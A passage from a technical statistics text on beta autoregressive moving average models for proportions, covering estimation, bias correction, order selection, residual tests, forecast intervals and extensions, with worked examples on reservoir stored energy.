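For a βARMA model with a logit link and constant precision, a short calculation shows that they are not enough. When μ_t is close to 1, the second shape parameter, s = (1 − μ_t)ν, is tiny and close to ν exp(−η_t). The probability that 1 − y_t is smaller than a small number u is then roughly u^s. Setting this equal to one half gives a median logit of about 0.69/s, or 0.69 exp(η_t)/ν. The median logit therefore grows exponentially with η_t, and multiplying it by a fixed coefficient such as 0.5 cannot bring it back down.

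In the stored-energy model, η_t = 5 corresponds to a mean of 0.993, and the median of the next linear predictor is then 8.9. If the predictor takes that value, the median of the following one is above 380, where the mean equals 1 to the precision of an ordinary computer. The series could return to the middle of the range at any step, but the probability shrinks so fast that there is a positive chance it never does. Because the series can reach such high values from any starting point, this is true wherever it starts. A stationary series would keep returning to the middle of its range, so this model has no stationary distribution. The same argument applies near 0, and to any βARMA(1,1) model with a logit link and constant precision unless φ_1 + θ_1 is zero.

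This matters more when the precision is low and the mean is close to a bound. In the stored-energy model, the expected value of the next linear predictor exceeds the current one once the mean passes about 0.96. A single observation of 0.99 can take the mean there, as the last row of the earlier table shows, so a long simulation of this model could get stuck near 1. For an unemployment rate of 4% and a precision of about 3,200, the smaller shape parameter is 128, and a runaway is too improbable to appear in any realistic sample. One-step forecasts do not rely on stationarity, but simulated forecasts far ahead could include runaway paths.

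Some changes to the model prevent the problem. In a purely autoregressive model, replacing past values above 0.999 with 0.999 and those below 0.001 with 0.001 before taking logits keeps the linear predictor within fixed limits. In the modified model of Zheng and colleagues, the expected logit equals the linear predictor, which removes the exponential push towards the bound. They also give conditions for stationarity that are easy to check. In *Generalized Autoregressive Moving Average Models with GARCH Errors*, Zheng, Xiao and Chen (2021) later let the variance of the logit depend on its own past and on past squared errors. They proved that this beta model also has a strictly stationary solution under conditions on its coefficients.

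## Estimating, choosing and checking a beta autoregressive model

### The likelihood and the score

The standard way to fit a βARMA model is conditional maximum likelihood. The method takes the first a = max(p, q) observations as given, because the formula for the mean needs that many past values, and adds up the log-densities of all later ones:

ℓ = Σ [log Γ(ν) − log Γ(μ_tν) − log Γ((1 − μ_t)ν) + (μ_tν − 1) log y_t + ((1 − μ_t)ν − 1) log(1 − y_t)]

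The sum runs from t = a + 1 to n. The coefficients α, φ_i and θ_j affect ℓ only through the means μ_t. The score is the set of derivatives of ℓ, all of which are zero at the maximum. For any coefficient κ in the formula for the mean, Bayer and colleagues give

∂ℓ/∂κ = ν Σ (logit(y_t) − E[logit(y_t)]) × (1/g′(μ_t)) × ∂η_t/∂κ

The expected logit has the same formula as in beta regression. The score uses the difference between each observed logit and its expected value under the model, whereas r_t is the difference between the observed logit and the logit of the mean. In the stored-energy example, where the mean was 0.85 and the observed value was 0.95, the difference used in the score is 2.94 − 1.99 = 0.95, while r_t is 1.21.

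The other two factors are weights. The first, 1/g′(μ_t), equals μ_t(1 − μ_t) with a logit link, which is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 and about 0.05 at a mean of 0.95. The second measures how much the linear predictor at time t changes with the coefficient.

No formula gives the maximum directly, so software searches for it numerically, usually with the BFGS algorithm. The starting values come from a least squares regression of g(y_t) on its own lags, with the moving average coefficients set to zero. Standard errors come from the inverse of the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves at its peak. This matrix links ν to the other coefficients, so errors in the estimated precision are correlated with errors in the φ's and θ's. Palm points out that this does not happen in ARIMA models.

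Scher lists conditions under which the estimates are consistent and roughly normal in large samples. They include the usual conditions on the roots of the ARMA polynomials, but also require the share of time the series spends in each part of its range to stabilise as the series gets longer. The root conditions do not guarantee this for a logit model with constant precision, because such a series can drift to one of its bounds. The usual standard errors are therefore most credible for a series that keeps moving back and forth through its range.

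### Moving average terms and the 2017 erratum

In a purely autoregressive model, the derivative ∂η_t/∂α is 1 and ∂η_t/∂φ_i is g(y_{t−i}). Moving average terms add a feedback. Raising α also raises last period's predictor η_{t−1}, which lowers last period's error g(y_{t−1}) − η_{t−1}, and the model carries θ_1 times that change into η_t. With one moving average term and no covariates, the derivatives are

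∂η_t/∂α = 1 − θ_1 ∂η_{t−1}/∂α

∂η_t/∂φ_i = g(y_{t−i}) − θ_1 ∂η_{t−1}/∂φ_i

∂η_t/∂θ_1 = r_{t−1} − θ_1 ∂η_{t−1}/∂θ_1

Software has to compute the errors and derivatives in order from the start of the series, and it usually sets the first ones to zero. The influence of these arbitrary values is multiplied by θ_1 at each step. In the stored-energy model, θ_1 = 0.3588, so less than 1% of the influence remains after five months. If θ_1 were above 1 in absolute value, the influence would grow.

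Rocha and Cribari-Neto published an erratum to their original paper in 2017. The erratum, which is Scher's source for these recursions, corrected the score and the information matrix for models with moving average terms. The error does not affect purely autoregressive models. With the feedback included, the derivative with respect to α in the stored-energy model starts at 1, falls to 0.64, rises to 0.77 and settles at 1/(1 + θ_1) = 0.74. A formula without the feedback would keep it at 1, which is 36% too high. An incorrect score can make the search stop away from the maximum, and an incorrect information matrix gives wrong standard errors.

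### Bias in small samples

Maximum likelihood tends to overestimate the precision of a βARMA model in a short series. Palm simulated 1,000 series of each length from a βAR(1) model with α = 1, φ_1 = −0.5 and ν = 20, and then corrected the estimates with a parametric bootstrap. The bootstrap simulates many new series (here also 1,000) from the fitted model and refits the model to each one. The average of the refitted estimates minus the original estimate is an estimate of the bias, and subtracting it gives

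corrected estimate = 2 × (original estimate) − (average of the refitted estimates)

With 30 observations, the original estimates of ν averaged 22.98 and the refitted ones 26.14, so the corrected estimates averaged 19.81.

| Observations | Average estimate of ν (true value 20) | Average after correction | Root mean squared error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.1 | 19.1 | 9.6 and 7.4 |
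| 30 | 23.0 | 19.8 | 7.5 and 6.3 |
| 50 | 21.8 | 20.0 | 5.0 and 4.3 |
| 100 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 3.1 and 2.9 |

If a forecaster uses a precision of 23 when the true value is 20, the standard deviation of the forecast distribution is about 6% too small.

The correction is less clearly useful for the other coefficients. In a βARMA(1,1) model with φ_1 = 0.5 and 30 observations, the average estimate of φ_1 was 0.37 before the correction and 0.46 after it. But the corrected estimates varied more, and the root mean squared error rose from 0.29 to 0.35. With 100 observations, the correction removed the bias in φ_1 with almost no increase in root mean squared error. The bootstrap also improved confidence intervals for the coefficients. The intervals with coverage closest to 95% used the original estimate, with the standard deviation of the refitted estimates as its standard error.

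The direction of the bias depends on the model. Bayer and colleagues simulated a seasonal βARMA model with a precision of 120, and their estimates averaged 97 with 100 observations and 112 with 500. A fixed rule, such as always reducing ν by a tenth, would have made those estimates worse. The bootstrap instead estimates the bias for the particular model and sample size.

### Flat likelihoods, the ridge penalty and software

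Sometimes the search for the maximum fails or ends at implausible values because the likelihood is almost flat in some direction. A βARMA(1,1) model shows how this can happen. If θ_1 = −φ_1, the two terms in the latest observation cancel, leaving

η_t = α + φ_1 η_{t−1}

The predictor then settles at the constant α/(1 − φ_1), whatever the data. The pairs (0.2, −0.2) and (0.8, −0.8) therefore describe the same long-run behaviour once α is adjusted to match. For a series with little autocorrelation, the likelihood is nearly flat along the line through these pairs, so small random variations in the data determine where the search stops.

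Cribari-Neto, Costa and Fonseca proposed a ridge penalty for this problem in 2025. *Beta autoregressive moving average models*, the 2026 manual of the R package betaARMA (not the 2009 paper with the same title), gives its form. The method maximises

ℓ − (n − a) w (α² + Σφ_i² + Σθ_j²), with w = 1/(n − a)^0.9

The penalty does not apply to ν or the covariate coefficients. Its total weight, (n − a)w, rises only from 1.6 with 100 usable observations to 2.0 with 1,000, while the information in the data grows tenfold, so the penalty matters less as the series gets longer. With 100 observations and leaving α aside, it subtracts 2.0 points from the log-likelihood for the pair (0.8, −0.8) and 0.1 for (0.2, −0.2). That is enough to decide between estimates where the log-likelihood is flat, but not to override strong evidence. For the stored-energy estimates, the whole penalty would be about 0.9 points.

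The package's documentation page, also titled *Beta autoregressive moving average models*, illustrates the method with monthly relative humidity in Brasília. For one choice of lags, the ordinary search did not converge, but the penalised search did. After dropping unnecessary terms, the analysts reached a stable model that passed the residual tests. However, a penalised fit has smaller standard errors than the data alone would justify, because the penalty adds curvature. According to the changelog, *betaARMA 1.2.0 (development)*, the package's reported information matrix includes this extra curvature.

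Version 1.2.0 of betaARMA, from May 2026, supports four link functions, covariates and the penalty, and implements the 2017 corrections. Its forecast function returns point forecasts but no intervals. BTSR, an R package by Prass and Pumi, also estimates βARMA models by maximum likelihood.

### Bayesian estimation

The ridge penalty has the same effect as a prior distribution. With 189 usable observations, the penalised estimates are the most probable values under independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.54. A full Bayesian analysis combines the prior with the likelihood to give a whole distribution of plausible coefficient values, called the posterior.

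Grande and colleagues developed a Bayesian analysis for βARMA models. They gave the φ's and θ's practically flat Gaussian priors, with a standard deviation of 20,000, and gave ν a gamma prior with mean 50 and variance 500. They drew from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method that uses the gradient of the log-posterior to move quickly between plausible values. In simulations with 200 observations and true values of φ_1 = 0.4, θ_1 = 0.4 and ν = 50, the posterior means averaged 0.41, 0.37 and 48.7. They simulated only 50 series per setting and reported average intervals, but not how often the intervals contained the true value, so the results are more informative about bias than about coverage.

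The prior for ν can bias the estimate if it has a small variance and a mean far from the true value. When the true precision was 50 and the prior had mean 100 and variance 25, the posterior mean was about 82, and the average 95% interval ran from 75 to 89. With the same prior mean but a variance of 2,000, the posterior mean was 49.

The posterior also gives a way to measure persistence on the link scale, where standard unit root tests are not available. For each draw of the coefficients, Grande and colleagues compute the roots of the autoregressive polynomial 1 − φ_1z − … − φ_pz^p and find the smallest modulus (distance from zero). The share of draws with a modulus below 1.05 is the posterior probability of a root near one. With a single lag, the root is 1/φ_1, so the threshold corresponds to φ_1 = 0.952, at which half of a shock to the logit remains after about 14 periods. They tested the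 method on βAR(2) series of 500 observations:

| True smallest modulus | Posterior probability of a modulus below 1.05 |
|---|---|
| 1.026 | 99.6% |
| 1.050 | 82% |
| 1.057 | 95% |
| 1.070 | 47% |
| 1.100 | 16% |
| 1.300 | 0% |

The method separates persistent series from clearly mean-reverting ones, but it cannot reliably distinguish values close to the threshold, as the 95% result for a true modulus of 1.057 shows. It also cannot show that a root is exactly one, because a continuous posterior assigns zero probability to any single value.

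For the stored-energy series, the posterior means of the βARMA(1,1) model were close to the maximum likelihood estimates. Grande and colleagues also compared models by their marginal likelihoods (the probability of the data averaged over the prior). The simpler βAR(1) had a log marginal likelihood 6.2 higher, which corresponds to odds of almost 500 to 1 in its favor. This result seems inconsistent with their 95% interval for θ_1, which runs from 0.16 to 0.51 and excludes zero. The discrepancy comes from the flat prior, which spreads the probability for θ_1 over tens of thousands of units, nearly all of them implausible values, and so lowers the larger model's marginal likelihood. Reducing the prior standard deviation for θ_1 from 20,000 to 1 would raise that model's log marginal likelihood by about log(20,000) = 9.9 and reverse the ranking. Priors this vague are harmless for estimating coefficients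 but unsuitable for choosing between models.

### Choosing the order

Most analysts choose p and q by minimizing an information criterion. The Akaike criterion is −2ℓ + 2k, where k is the number of parameters. The Schwarz criterion replaces 2k with k log n, which is a larger penalty in all but tiny samples. Both penalties rest on large-sample theory.

A bootstrap criterion estimates the penalty from the fitted model instead. Scher simulated 250 series from each candidate, re-estimated the coefficients on each series and measured how much worse those coefficients fitted the original data. The penalty is twice the average rise in −2ℓ. In large samples this rise is close to k, so the penalty is close to the Akaike criterion's 2k. In short series, the re-estimated coefficients of an overly complex model vary widely and fit the original data badly, so the model's penalty is larger.

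Scher compared the criteria on 5,000 simulated series for each of 18 models, with a precision of 120. On average, they found the true order in these shares of cases:

| Observations | Akaike | Schwarz | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 39% | 65% |
| 150 | 82% | 85% | 90% |
| 250 | 86% | 92% | 95% |

These averages are flattering, because for purely autoregressive series the search covered only autoregressive models, and likewise for pure moving averages. An analyst normally doesn't know the type in advance. Scher repeated some of the simulations with a wider search or with a precision of 12, using 150 observations:

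| True model and search | Akaike | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| βAR(2), autoregressive candidates only | 93% | 96% |
| βAR(2), 21 candidates of all types | 44% | 79% |
| βAR(2), autoregressive candidates only, ν = 12 | 82% | 95% |
| βARMA(1,1) | 60% | 79% |
| βARMA(1,1), ν = 12 | 20% | 54% |

Low precision hurts order selection most when the true model has both autoregressive and moving average terms. This matters for the stored energy series, whose estimated precision is just under 12. Scher used the Akaike criterion to choose the βARMA(1,1) model for that series, but the criterion selected the correct order in only a fifth of the comparable simulations.

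The bootstrap criterion takes more computing. With p and q each up to 3, there are 15 candidate models, and refitting each one 250 times takes 3,750 fits. Choosing the model with the lowest mean absolute error on held-out data found the true order in only 17% to 23% of Scher's simulations. However, a model with the wrong order can still forecast well if its extra or missing terms are small.

Comparing models with different maximum lags needs some care, because a model with twelve lags leaves eleven more observations out of the likelihood than a model with one lag. For stored energy, each observation adds about 0.8 to ℓ, so this alone would make the twelve-lag model look worse by about 18 points on the Akaike criterion. Bayer and colleagues correct for this by multiplying ℓ by n/(n − a). Fitting all candidates to the same observations also solves the problem.

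### Residuals and portmanteau tests

A well-fitting model leaves no predictable pattern in its residuals. The Pearson residual divides the error by its estimated standard deviation:

(y_t − μ_t)/√(μ_t(1 − μ_t)/(1 + ν))

Like the original-scale error, the standardized residual is uncorrelated over time if the model is correct, so it suits tests for autocorrelation. However, it is not Gaussian. When y_t has a conditional mean of 0.85 and a precision of 11.76, the residual cannot exceed 1.5, because y_t cannot exceed 1. An analyst who looks for residuals above 3 would therefore miss any unusually high value of y_t in this case.

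The quantile residual avoids this. It converts the probability that the fitted beta distribution assigns to values below y_t into the corresponding point of a standard normal distribution. For an observation of 0.99 in the same month, the Pearson residual is 1.4 and the quantile residual is 2.3, because the fitted distribution gives a value that high a probability of only about 1%. Quantile residuals should look standard normal if the whole distribution fits, not just the mean. Bayer and colleagues use a different residual, which divides the difference that appears in the score, logit(y_t) − E[logit(y_t)], by its standard deviation and equals 2.8 for this observation.

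Portmanteau tests check several autocorrelations at once. The null hypothesis is that the first m residual autocorrelations are all zero. The Ljung–Box statistic is

Q = N(N + 2) Σ ρ_k²/(N − k), summed over k = 1 to m

where N is the number of residuals and ρ_k is their correlation at lag k. The Monti test uses partial autocorrelations, which measure the correlation at lag k after allowing for the shorter lags. Scher proved that in large samples both statistics follow a chi-squared distribution with m − p − q degrees of freedom if the βARMA model is correct and meets the conditions for the large-sample theory.

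The choice of m affects the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a wrong model. Suppose 189 residuals from a model with one coefficient have a correlation of 0.25 at lag 1 and are otherwise random. That lag adds about 12 to Q, and every other lag adds about 1. With m = 5, Q is around 16 and the 5% critical value is 9.5. With m = 25, Q is around 36 and the critical value is 36.4, so the test could easily miss the same fault. Seasonal data still need a fairly large m, because a missed yearly pattern appears at lags 12 and 24. Bayer and colleagues suggest twice the length of the season or 10, whichever is larger.

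Scher compared the power of these tests with several others, including two that apply the arcsine function to the correlations to stabilise their variance. One of these, Q4, uses partial autocorrelations and was the most powerful test when the fitted model lacked a moving average term. The other, by Kwan and Sim, uses ordinary autocorrelations and was the most powerful when the model lacked an autoregressive term, with Q4 usually second unless m was small. The Monti test was among the weakest in several of those cases. With only 50 observations, the chi-squared critical values were often inaccurate, but bootstrap critical values gave false alarm rates between 4% and 6% at a nominal 5% level.

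The stored-energy series shows how much the choice can matter. Scher fitted a βAR(1) model, which leaves out the moving average term, and obtained these p-values:

| Test | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ljung–Box | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.182 |
| Monti | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| Q4 | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.045 |

An analyst who ran only the Ljung–Box test with m = 30 would have accepted this model. The βARMA(1,1) model passed every test except a rank-based one at small m. This is further evidence against the βAR(1) model that the marginal likelihoods favoured.

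A portmanteau test does not check the variance or the shape of the distribution. The βARMA(1,1) model passed even though its constant precision requires the variance to be proportional to μ(1 − μ), and Scher found elsewhere that the variance of stored energy does not follow this pattern.

### The steps in practice

1. Plot the series and its logits. Check for exact zeros and ones, and decide whether to include seasonal terms or other covariates.
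2. Fit a small set of candidates to the same observations, with p and q up to about 3, using software that includes the 2017 corrections. Check that each search converged, and try other starting values if the estimates look odd.
3. If an autoregressive and a moving average coefficient nearly cancel, drop both. If the search still fails, use the ridge penalty.
4. Compare the candidates with an information criterion. With fewer than about 150 observations, or a precision near 12, use the bootstrap version and keep any close competitors.
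5. Test the Pearson residuals for autocorrelation at a small m and, for seasonal data, at a larger one. With about 50 observations, use bootstrap critical values.
6. Compare the quantile residuals with a normal distribution, and plot their squares against the fitted means. If their spread changes with the mean, let the precision vary or try another link.
7. With fewer than about 100 observations, correct the precision for bias before computing prediction intervals.

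## Forecasts several steps ahead and their intervals

A βARMA model directly gives the whole forecast distribution one step ahead, because next month's value is beta distributed with a known mean and precision. For later months, the mean depends on values not yet observed. A forecaster can replace these values with forecasts, which is quick but approximate, or simulate them.

### The plug-in recursion

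Let n be the forecast origin. The plug-in forecast h steps ahead starts from the linear predictor

η_{n+h} = α + φ_1 g*_{n+h−1} + … + φ_p g*_{n+h−p} + θ_1 r*_{n+h−1} + … + θ_q r*_{n+h−q}

For dates up to the forecast origin, g* is the link function applied to the observed value, and r* is the residual. For later dates, g* is the link function applied to the earlier forecast, and r* is zero. The forecast is the inverse link of η_{n+h}, so it lies inside the unit interval at every horizon, whatever the coefficients.

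In the stored-energy example, the reservoirs stood at 0.95 in a month when the model had expected 0.85. The linear predictor for the next month was 2.321 and the mean was 0.911. For the month after that, the recursion gives

0.3452 + 0.5235 × 2.321 = 1.560

and the inverse logit of 1.560 is 0.826. Later forecasts repeat the same step:

| Months ahead | Linear predictor | Plug-in forecast |
|---|---|---|
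| 1 | 2.321 | 0.911 |
| 2 | 1.560 | 0.826 |
| 3 | 1.162 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 0.722 |
| 6 | 0.787 | 0.687 |
| Long run | 0.724 | 0.674 |

The moving average coefficient directly affects only the first forecast, since all later errors are set to zero. The betaARMA documentation's *forecast.barma* (2026) describes a function that computes these forecasts, six steps ahead by default. If the model has covariates, the user must supply their future values. That is easy for a trend or a yearly cycle, but Grande and colleagues point out that a random covariate, such as rainfall, often needs its own forecasting model.

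### Two errors that partly cancel

The expected value two months ahead is the second month's mean averaged over all possible first-month values. The plug-in forecast equals this average in a linear model, but generally not in a βARMA model with a logit link.

The recursion sets next month's link-scale error to zero, but this error averages 0.50 when the mean is 0.911. The error enters the following month's predictor with weight φ_1 + θ_1 = 0.882, so the average predictor is 1.560 + 0.882 × 0.50 = 2.00. The inverse logit of 2.00 is 0.881, well above the plug-in forecast of 0.826.

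However, 0.881 is too high. The predictor varies around 2.00 with a standard deviation of 1.13. The inverse logit curves downwards above zero, so by Jensen's inequality this variation lowers the average. Numerical integration over next month's beta distribution gives an expected value of 0.840.

Ignoring the average error thus makes the forecast 0.054 too low, and ignoring the curvature makes it 0.041 too high. About three quarters of the first error cancels, leaving the plug-in forecast 0.013 too low. The same calculation from other starting points gives:

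| One-step mean | Two-step plug-in forecast | With the average error included | Actual two-step mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.580 |
| 0.778 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 0.736 |
| 0.911 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.840 |
| 0.978 | 0.911 | 0.990 | 0.930 |

Correcting only for the average error would make the last three forecasts worse. A forecaster should correct for both or for neither.

An approximation shows when the errors cancel. Write f_1 and f_2 for the plug-in forecasts one and two steps ahead, and b for the weight φ_1 + θ_1. Then

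actual mean − f_2 ≈ b[(2f_1 − 1) − b(2f_2 − 1)] × f_2(1 − f_2)/(2f_1(1 − f_1)(1 + ν))

The term with 2f_1 − 1 comes from the average error, and the term with 2f_2 − 1 comes from the curvature. They cancel if b = 1 and the two forecasts are equal. In the stored-energy example, the formula gives 0.015, close to the exact 0.013. The gap shrinks as the precision rises. For an unemployment rate of 4% with a precision of about 3,200, the gap is well below a hundredth of a percentage point for any b between 0 and 1, so the plug-in forecast is good enough.

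In the modified model by Zheng and colleagues, the link-scale errors have mean exactly zero, so the plug-in forecast equals the conditional mean of the logit at every horizon. But the inverse logit is still curved, and nothing now offsets the effect of that curvature, so computing the mean of the proportion still requires integration or simulation.

Models of a conditional quantile have a related problem. *Quantile autoregressive moving average models for ratio-based bounded time series* uses the same recursion and sets future errors to zero because their conditional quantile is zero. Beyond one step, this amounts to assuming that the value in every intermediate month equals the chosen quantile. Suppose the link-scale errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the model has one autoregressive term of 0.5. The true 90th percentile two steps ahead is then 1.43σ above the median on the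 link scale, while the recursion puts it 1.92σ above. The recursion is exact for the median in this example.

### Simulating the forecast distribution

Simulation avoids both errors because it never replaces an unknown value with a single number. For the stored-energy model, the steps are:

1. Start with the known linear predictor for the first month, 2.321, and its mean, 0.911.
2. Draw a value y from the beta distribution with that mean and precision 11.76.
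3. Compute the link-scale error, logit(y) minus the linear predictor.
4. Put logit(y) and the error into the formula to obtain the next month's predictor and mean.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last month of interest.
6. Generate 10,000 such paths. At each horizon, their average estimates the mean, and the 250th and 9,750th values in increasing order are the ends of the 95% interval.

If the first draw is 0.80, for example, the error is 1.386 − 2.321 = −0.935 and the second month's mean is 0.676. If the first draw is 0.98, the error is 1.571 and the mean is 0.950. The second month's value in each path is then drawn around that path's mean.

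This variation in the mean accounts for much of the uncertainty. Two months ahead, the exact standard deviation is 0.151, nearly twice the 0.080 for one month ahead. Using the plug-in mean of 0.826 and keeping the precision at 11.76 would give 0.106, which is 30% too small. With 10,000 paths, the sampling error in the estimated mean is about 0.0015, much smaller than the 0.013 error of the plug-in forecast.

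Long simulations of this model need checking for runaway paths. In the example, about 1.7% of paths already have a mean above 0.993 for the second month. Such paths can raise the simulated mean and push the upper end of the interval towards 1. The forecaster can count them and see how much the results change when past values in the formula are capped at 0.999. If the change is large, the model is unsuitable for that horizon.

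### Adding uncertainty about the parameters

The simulation above treats the estimated coefficients and precision as if they were the true values, which makes the intervals too narrow. Grande and colleagues instead draw a new set of parameters from the posterior distribution for each simulated path. The spread of the paths then includes both the randomness of future months and the uncertainty about the parameters.

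For stored energy, the 95% interval for the precision runs from 8.7 to 12.9. At a mean of 0.911, these limits imply one-step standard deviations of 0.092 and 0.076. Uncertainty about α and φ_1 matters more at longer horizons because these coefficients determine the level to which the forecasts return.

The parameters in each set have to be drawn jointly from the posterior. The posterior intervals are 0.19 to 0.55 for α and 0.37 to 0.66 for φ_1. The long-run plug-in forecast would be 0.83 using both upper ends and 0.57 using both lower ends. Independent draws would produce such combinations too often if the data determine the average level better than either coefficient, as they usually do.

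A forecaster who has fitted the model by maximum likelihood can draw parameter sets from a multivariate normal distribution centred on the estimates, with their estimated covariance matrix, or use the refitted parameters from a parametric bootstrap. The bootstrap takes longer but doesn't assume that the estimates are roughly normally distributed, an assumption that is doubtful in short series.

### Three interval methods

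In *Prediction Intervals in Beta Autoregressive Moving Average Model*, Palm (2016) developed several methods for computing intervals, two of which need no simulation. Palm and colleagues later compared the methods in detail.

The normal approximation works on the link scale. It takes the logit of the plug-in forecast, adds and subtracts a multiple of an estimated standard deviation (1.645 for a 90% interval), and transforms both ends back. With a logit link, the estimated variance at horizon h is

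V_h = (1 + Ψ_1² + … + Ψ_{h−1}²)/(f_h(1 − f_h)(1 + ν))

Here f_h is the plug-in forecast, and Ψ_j is the share of a link-scale error that remains in the logit j steps later. In a βARMA(1,1) model, Ψ_1 is φ_1 + θ_1, and each later Ψ_j is φ_1 times the previous one.

The beta-quantile method uses the same V_h but assumes that the future value has a beta distribution around the plug-in forecast, with a precision that falls as the horizon grows. The formula for this precision simplifies to

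1 + ν_h = (1 + ν)/(1 + Ψ_1² + … + Ψ_{h−1}²)

The ends of the interval are quantiles of that beta distribution. For stored energy two months ahead, Ψ_1 is 0.882, so the precision falls from 11.76 to 6.2. The standard deviation is then 0.141, fairly close to the exact 0.151.

The third method is the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap. It simulates many series from the fitted model, refits the model to each one and records standardized forecast errors on the logit scale. It then applies quantiles of these errors to the original forecast to get the interval. The bias correction shifts the chosen quantiles to adjust for bias, and the acceleration shifts them to adjust for skewness. Because the method refits the model, its intervals include uncertainty about the parameters, which the other two methods leave out.

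### Coverage in simulations

Palm and colleagues simulated 1,000 series from each of six models with a precision of 120. They fitted the model to 100 observations of each series, computed 90% intervals for the next ten and counted how often the outcomes fell inside. BCa used 1,000 bootstrap series for every simulated series. The average coverage over the ten horizons was:

| Model and approximate mean | Normal approximation | Beta quantiles | BCa |
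|---|---|---|---|
| βARMA(1,1), 0.4 | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.908 |
| βARMA(1,1), 0.9 | 0.415 | 0.932 | 0.898 |
| βAR(2), 0.4 | 0.888 | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| βAR(2), 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.878 | 0.873 |
| βMA(2), 0.4 | 0.849 | 0.904 | 0.894 |
| βMA(2), 0.9 | 0.769 | 0.911 | 0.891 |

They recommend BCa as the most reliable method. It was clearly better for the two βARMA(1,1) models, but beta quantiles gave coverage closer to 90% for both autoregressive models and one of the moving average models. With 1,000 series, the standard error of the coverage at a single horizon is just under 0.01, so several of these differences may be due to chance. However, one-step coverage for the βAR(2) model with a mean near 0.4 was 0.814 for BCa and 0.895 for beta quantiles, a difference too large to be due to chance.

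A simpler bootstrap did about as well as BCa for the βARMA(1,1) models. It builds new series from randomly resampled residuals and takes the interval directly from the quantiles of the simulated values. Its average coverage was 0.902 for series with a mean near 0.4 and 0.908 for series with a mean near 0.9. But when the mean was near 0.4, its one-step intervals covered 95% of outcomes and were 0.226 wide on average, compared with 0.172 for BCa.

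All these results are for a precision of 120. The paper states that other values gave similar results but does not report them. For a series such as stored energy, with a precision near 12, the distributions are much more skewed and the approximations behind the two simple methods are less accurate.

### The coverage of 41.5%

Intervals based on the normal approximation covered only 41.5% of outcomes for the βARMA(1,1) model with a mean near 0.9. Skewness has too small an effect to explain this low coverage, although Palm and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason because a normal distribution fits poorly when the mean is close to a bound.

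The model's coefficients imply a long-run mean of about 0.938. At that mean and a precision of 120, the normal-approximation formula gives a one-step interval from 0.890 to 0.966. Because the beta distribution is skewed, it puts about 3% of its probability below this interval and 8% above it, but the interval still covers about 89% of outcomes when the parameters are known.

The preprint of the article reports an average one-step width of 0.026, compared with 0.082 in the same simulations for the beta-quantile intervals, which use the same variance estimate. A width of 0.026 is enough on its own to explain the low coverage. The BCa intervals were about 0.078 wide and covered 90% of outcomes, and under a normal distribution an interval a third as wide would cover about 42%.

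The coverage matches the width, so a misprint in the table is unlikely. The program probably computed something other than the stated formula. The same pattern appears for the βAR(2) model with a mean near 0.9, where the one-step width was 0.035 for the normal approximation and 0.084 for beta quantiles. The 41.5% figure is therefore weak evidence against the normal approximation itself.

The results for the βARMA(1,1) model with a mean near 0.4 contain another inconsistency. The stated coefficients are φ_1 = −0.4 and θ_1 = 0.3, so only a tenth of an error should carry over to the next step, with its sign reversed, and the intervals should widen by less than 1% over ten steps. The reported beta-quantile intervals widened from 0.147 to 0.234, while their coverage changed little. Coverage would have risen if the intervals had widened more than the forecast errors grew, so the simulated series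 probably had different coefficients from the stated ones. The comparison between methods may still hold, but for a more persistent series than the one described.

### The Cantareira reservoirs

Palm and colleagues also applied the methods to the water level of São Paulo's Cantareira system. They fitted a βARMA model with four autoregressive terms to all but the last ten months and computed 90% intervals for those ten months. The estimated precision was 86.4.

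| Method | Months covered, out of 10 | Average width | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 8 | 0.212 | 0.085 |
| Beta quantiles | 10 | 0.350 | 0.070 |
| Bootstrap prediction errors | 7 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| BCa | 10 | 0.899 | 0.180 |
| Bootstrap from blocks of data | 4 | 0.710 | 0.561 |
| Bootstrap from residuals | 9 | 0.657 | 0.150 |

The score is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside it, a penalty proportional to the distance between the outcome and the nearer end. Narrow intervals that contain the outcome therefore get the best scores.

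The BCa intervals covered all ten months, but their average width was 0.899, roughly the span from 0.05 to 0.95, which gives a water manager almost no information. The beta quantile intervals covered the same ten months, were less than half as wide, and had the best score. BCa had the second-worst score, but the paper recommends it for this series as well.

The interval's width stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 when the number of bootstrap samples varied from 500 to 5,000, so using too few samples cannot explain it. The persistence of the series may partly explain the width. The four autoregressive coefficients sum to 0.94, so small changes in the refitted coefficients can lead to very different forecasts ten months ahead.

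The number of months covered is weak evidence for or against the intervals. Even if the ten outcomes were independent, correct 90% intervals would cover all ten only 35% of the time, and eight or fewer 26% of the time. But the water level changes slowly, so an interval that misses one month is likely to miss the next. Testing the methods properly on this series would require forecasts from many origins.

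Every method in the table, including BCa, gives intervals that stay between 0 and 1, unlike the ARMA intervals for this series. For a persistent series like this one, the beta-quantile interval is a reasonable first choice because it requires only one model fit and a short formula. A forecaster who needs the mean, or the probability of an event that spans several months, can simulate paths with varying parameters instead.

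## Extensions and other models that respect the bounds

The basic βARMA model assumes that the series never equals 0 or 1, that its bounds and precision stay constant, and that the effect of past errors fades quickly. Many real series violate at least one of these assumptions. Changing one or two of the model's equations is usually enough to handle them, but some statisticians have replaced the beta distribution or the ARMA formula.

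### Exact zeros and ones

A single value of exactly 0 or 1 breaks the beta likelihood. The inflated βARMA model by Bayer and colleagues gives the two bounds their own probabilities:

P(y_t = 0) = π_0(1 − μ_t) and P(y_t = 1) = π_1 μ_t

Here π_0 and π_1 are constants between 0 and 1. With the remaining probability, y_t follows a beta distribution, with its mean adjusted so that the overall mean of y_t is still μ_t. For example, if π_0 = 0.21, π_1 = 0 and μ_t = 0.5, the probability of a zero is about 10%, and the nonzero values average 0.56.

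The formula for the mean also has to change, because the logit of a past zero is undefined. Past values therefore enter directly:

g(μ_t) = α + φ_1 y_{t−1} + … + θ_1(y_{t−1} − μ_{t−1}) + …

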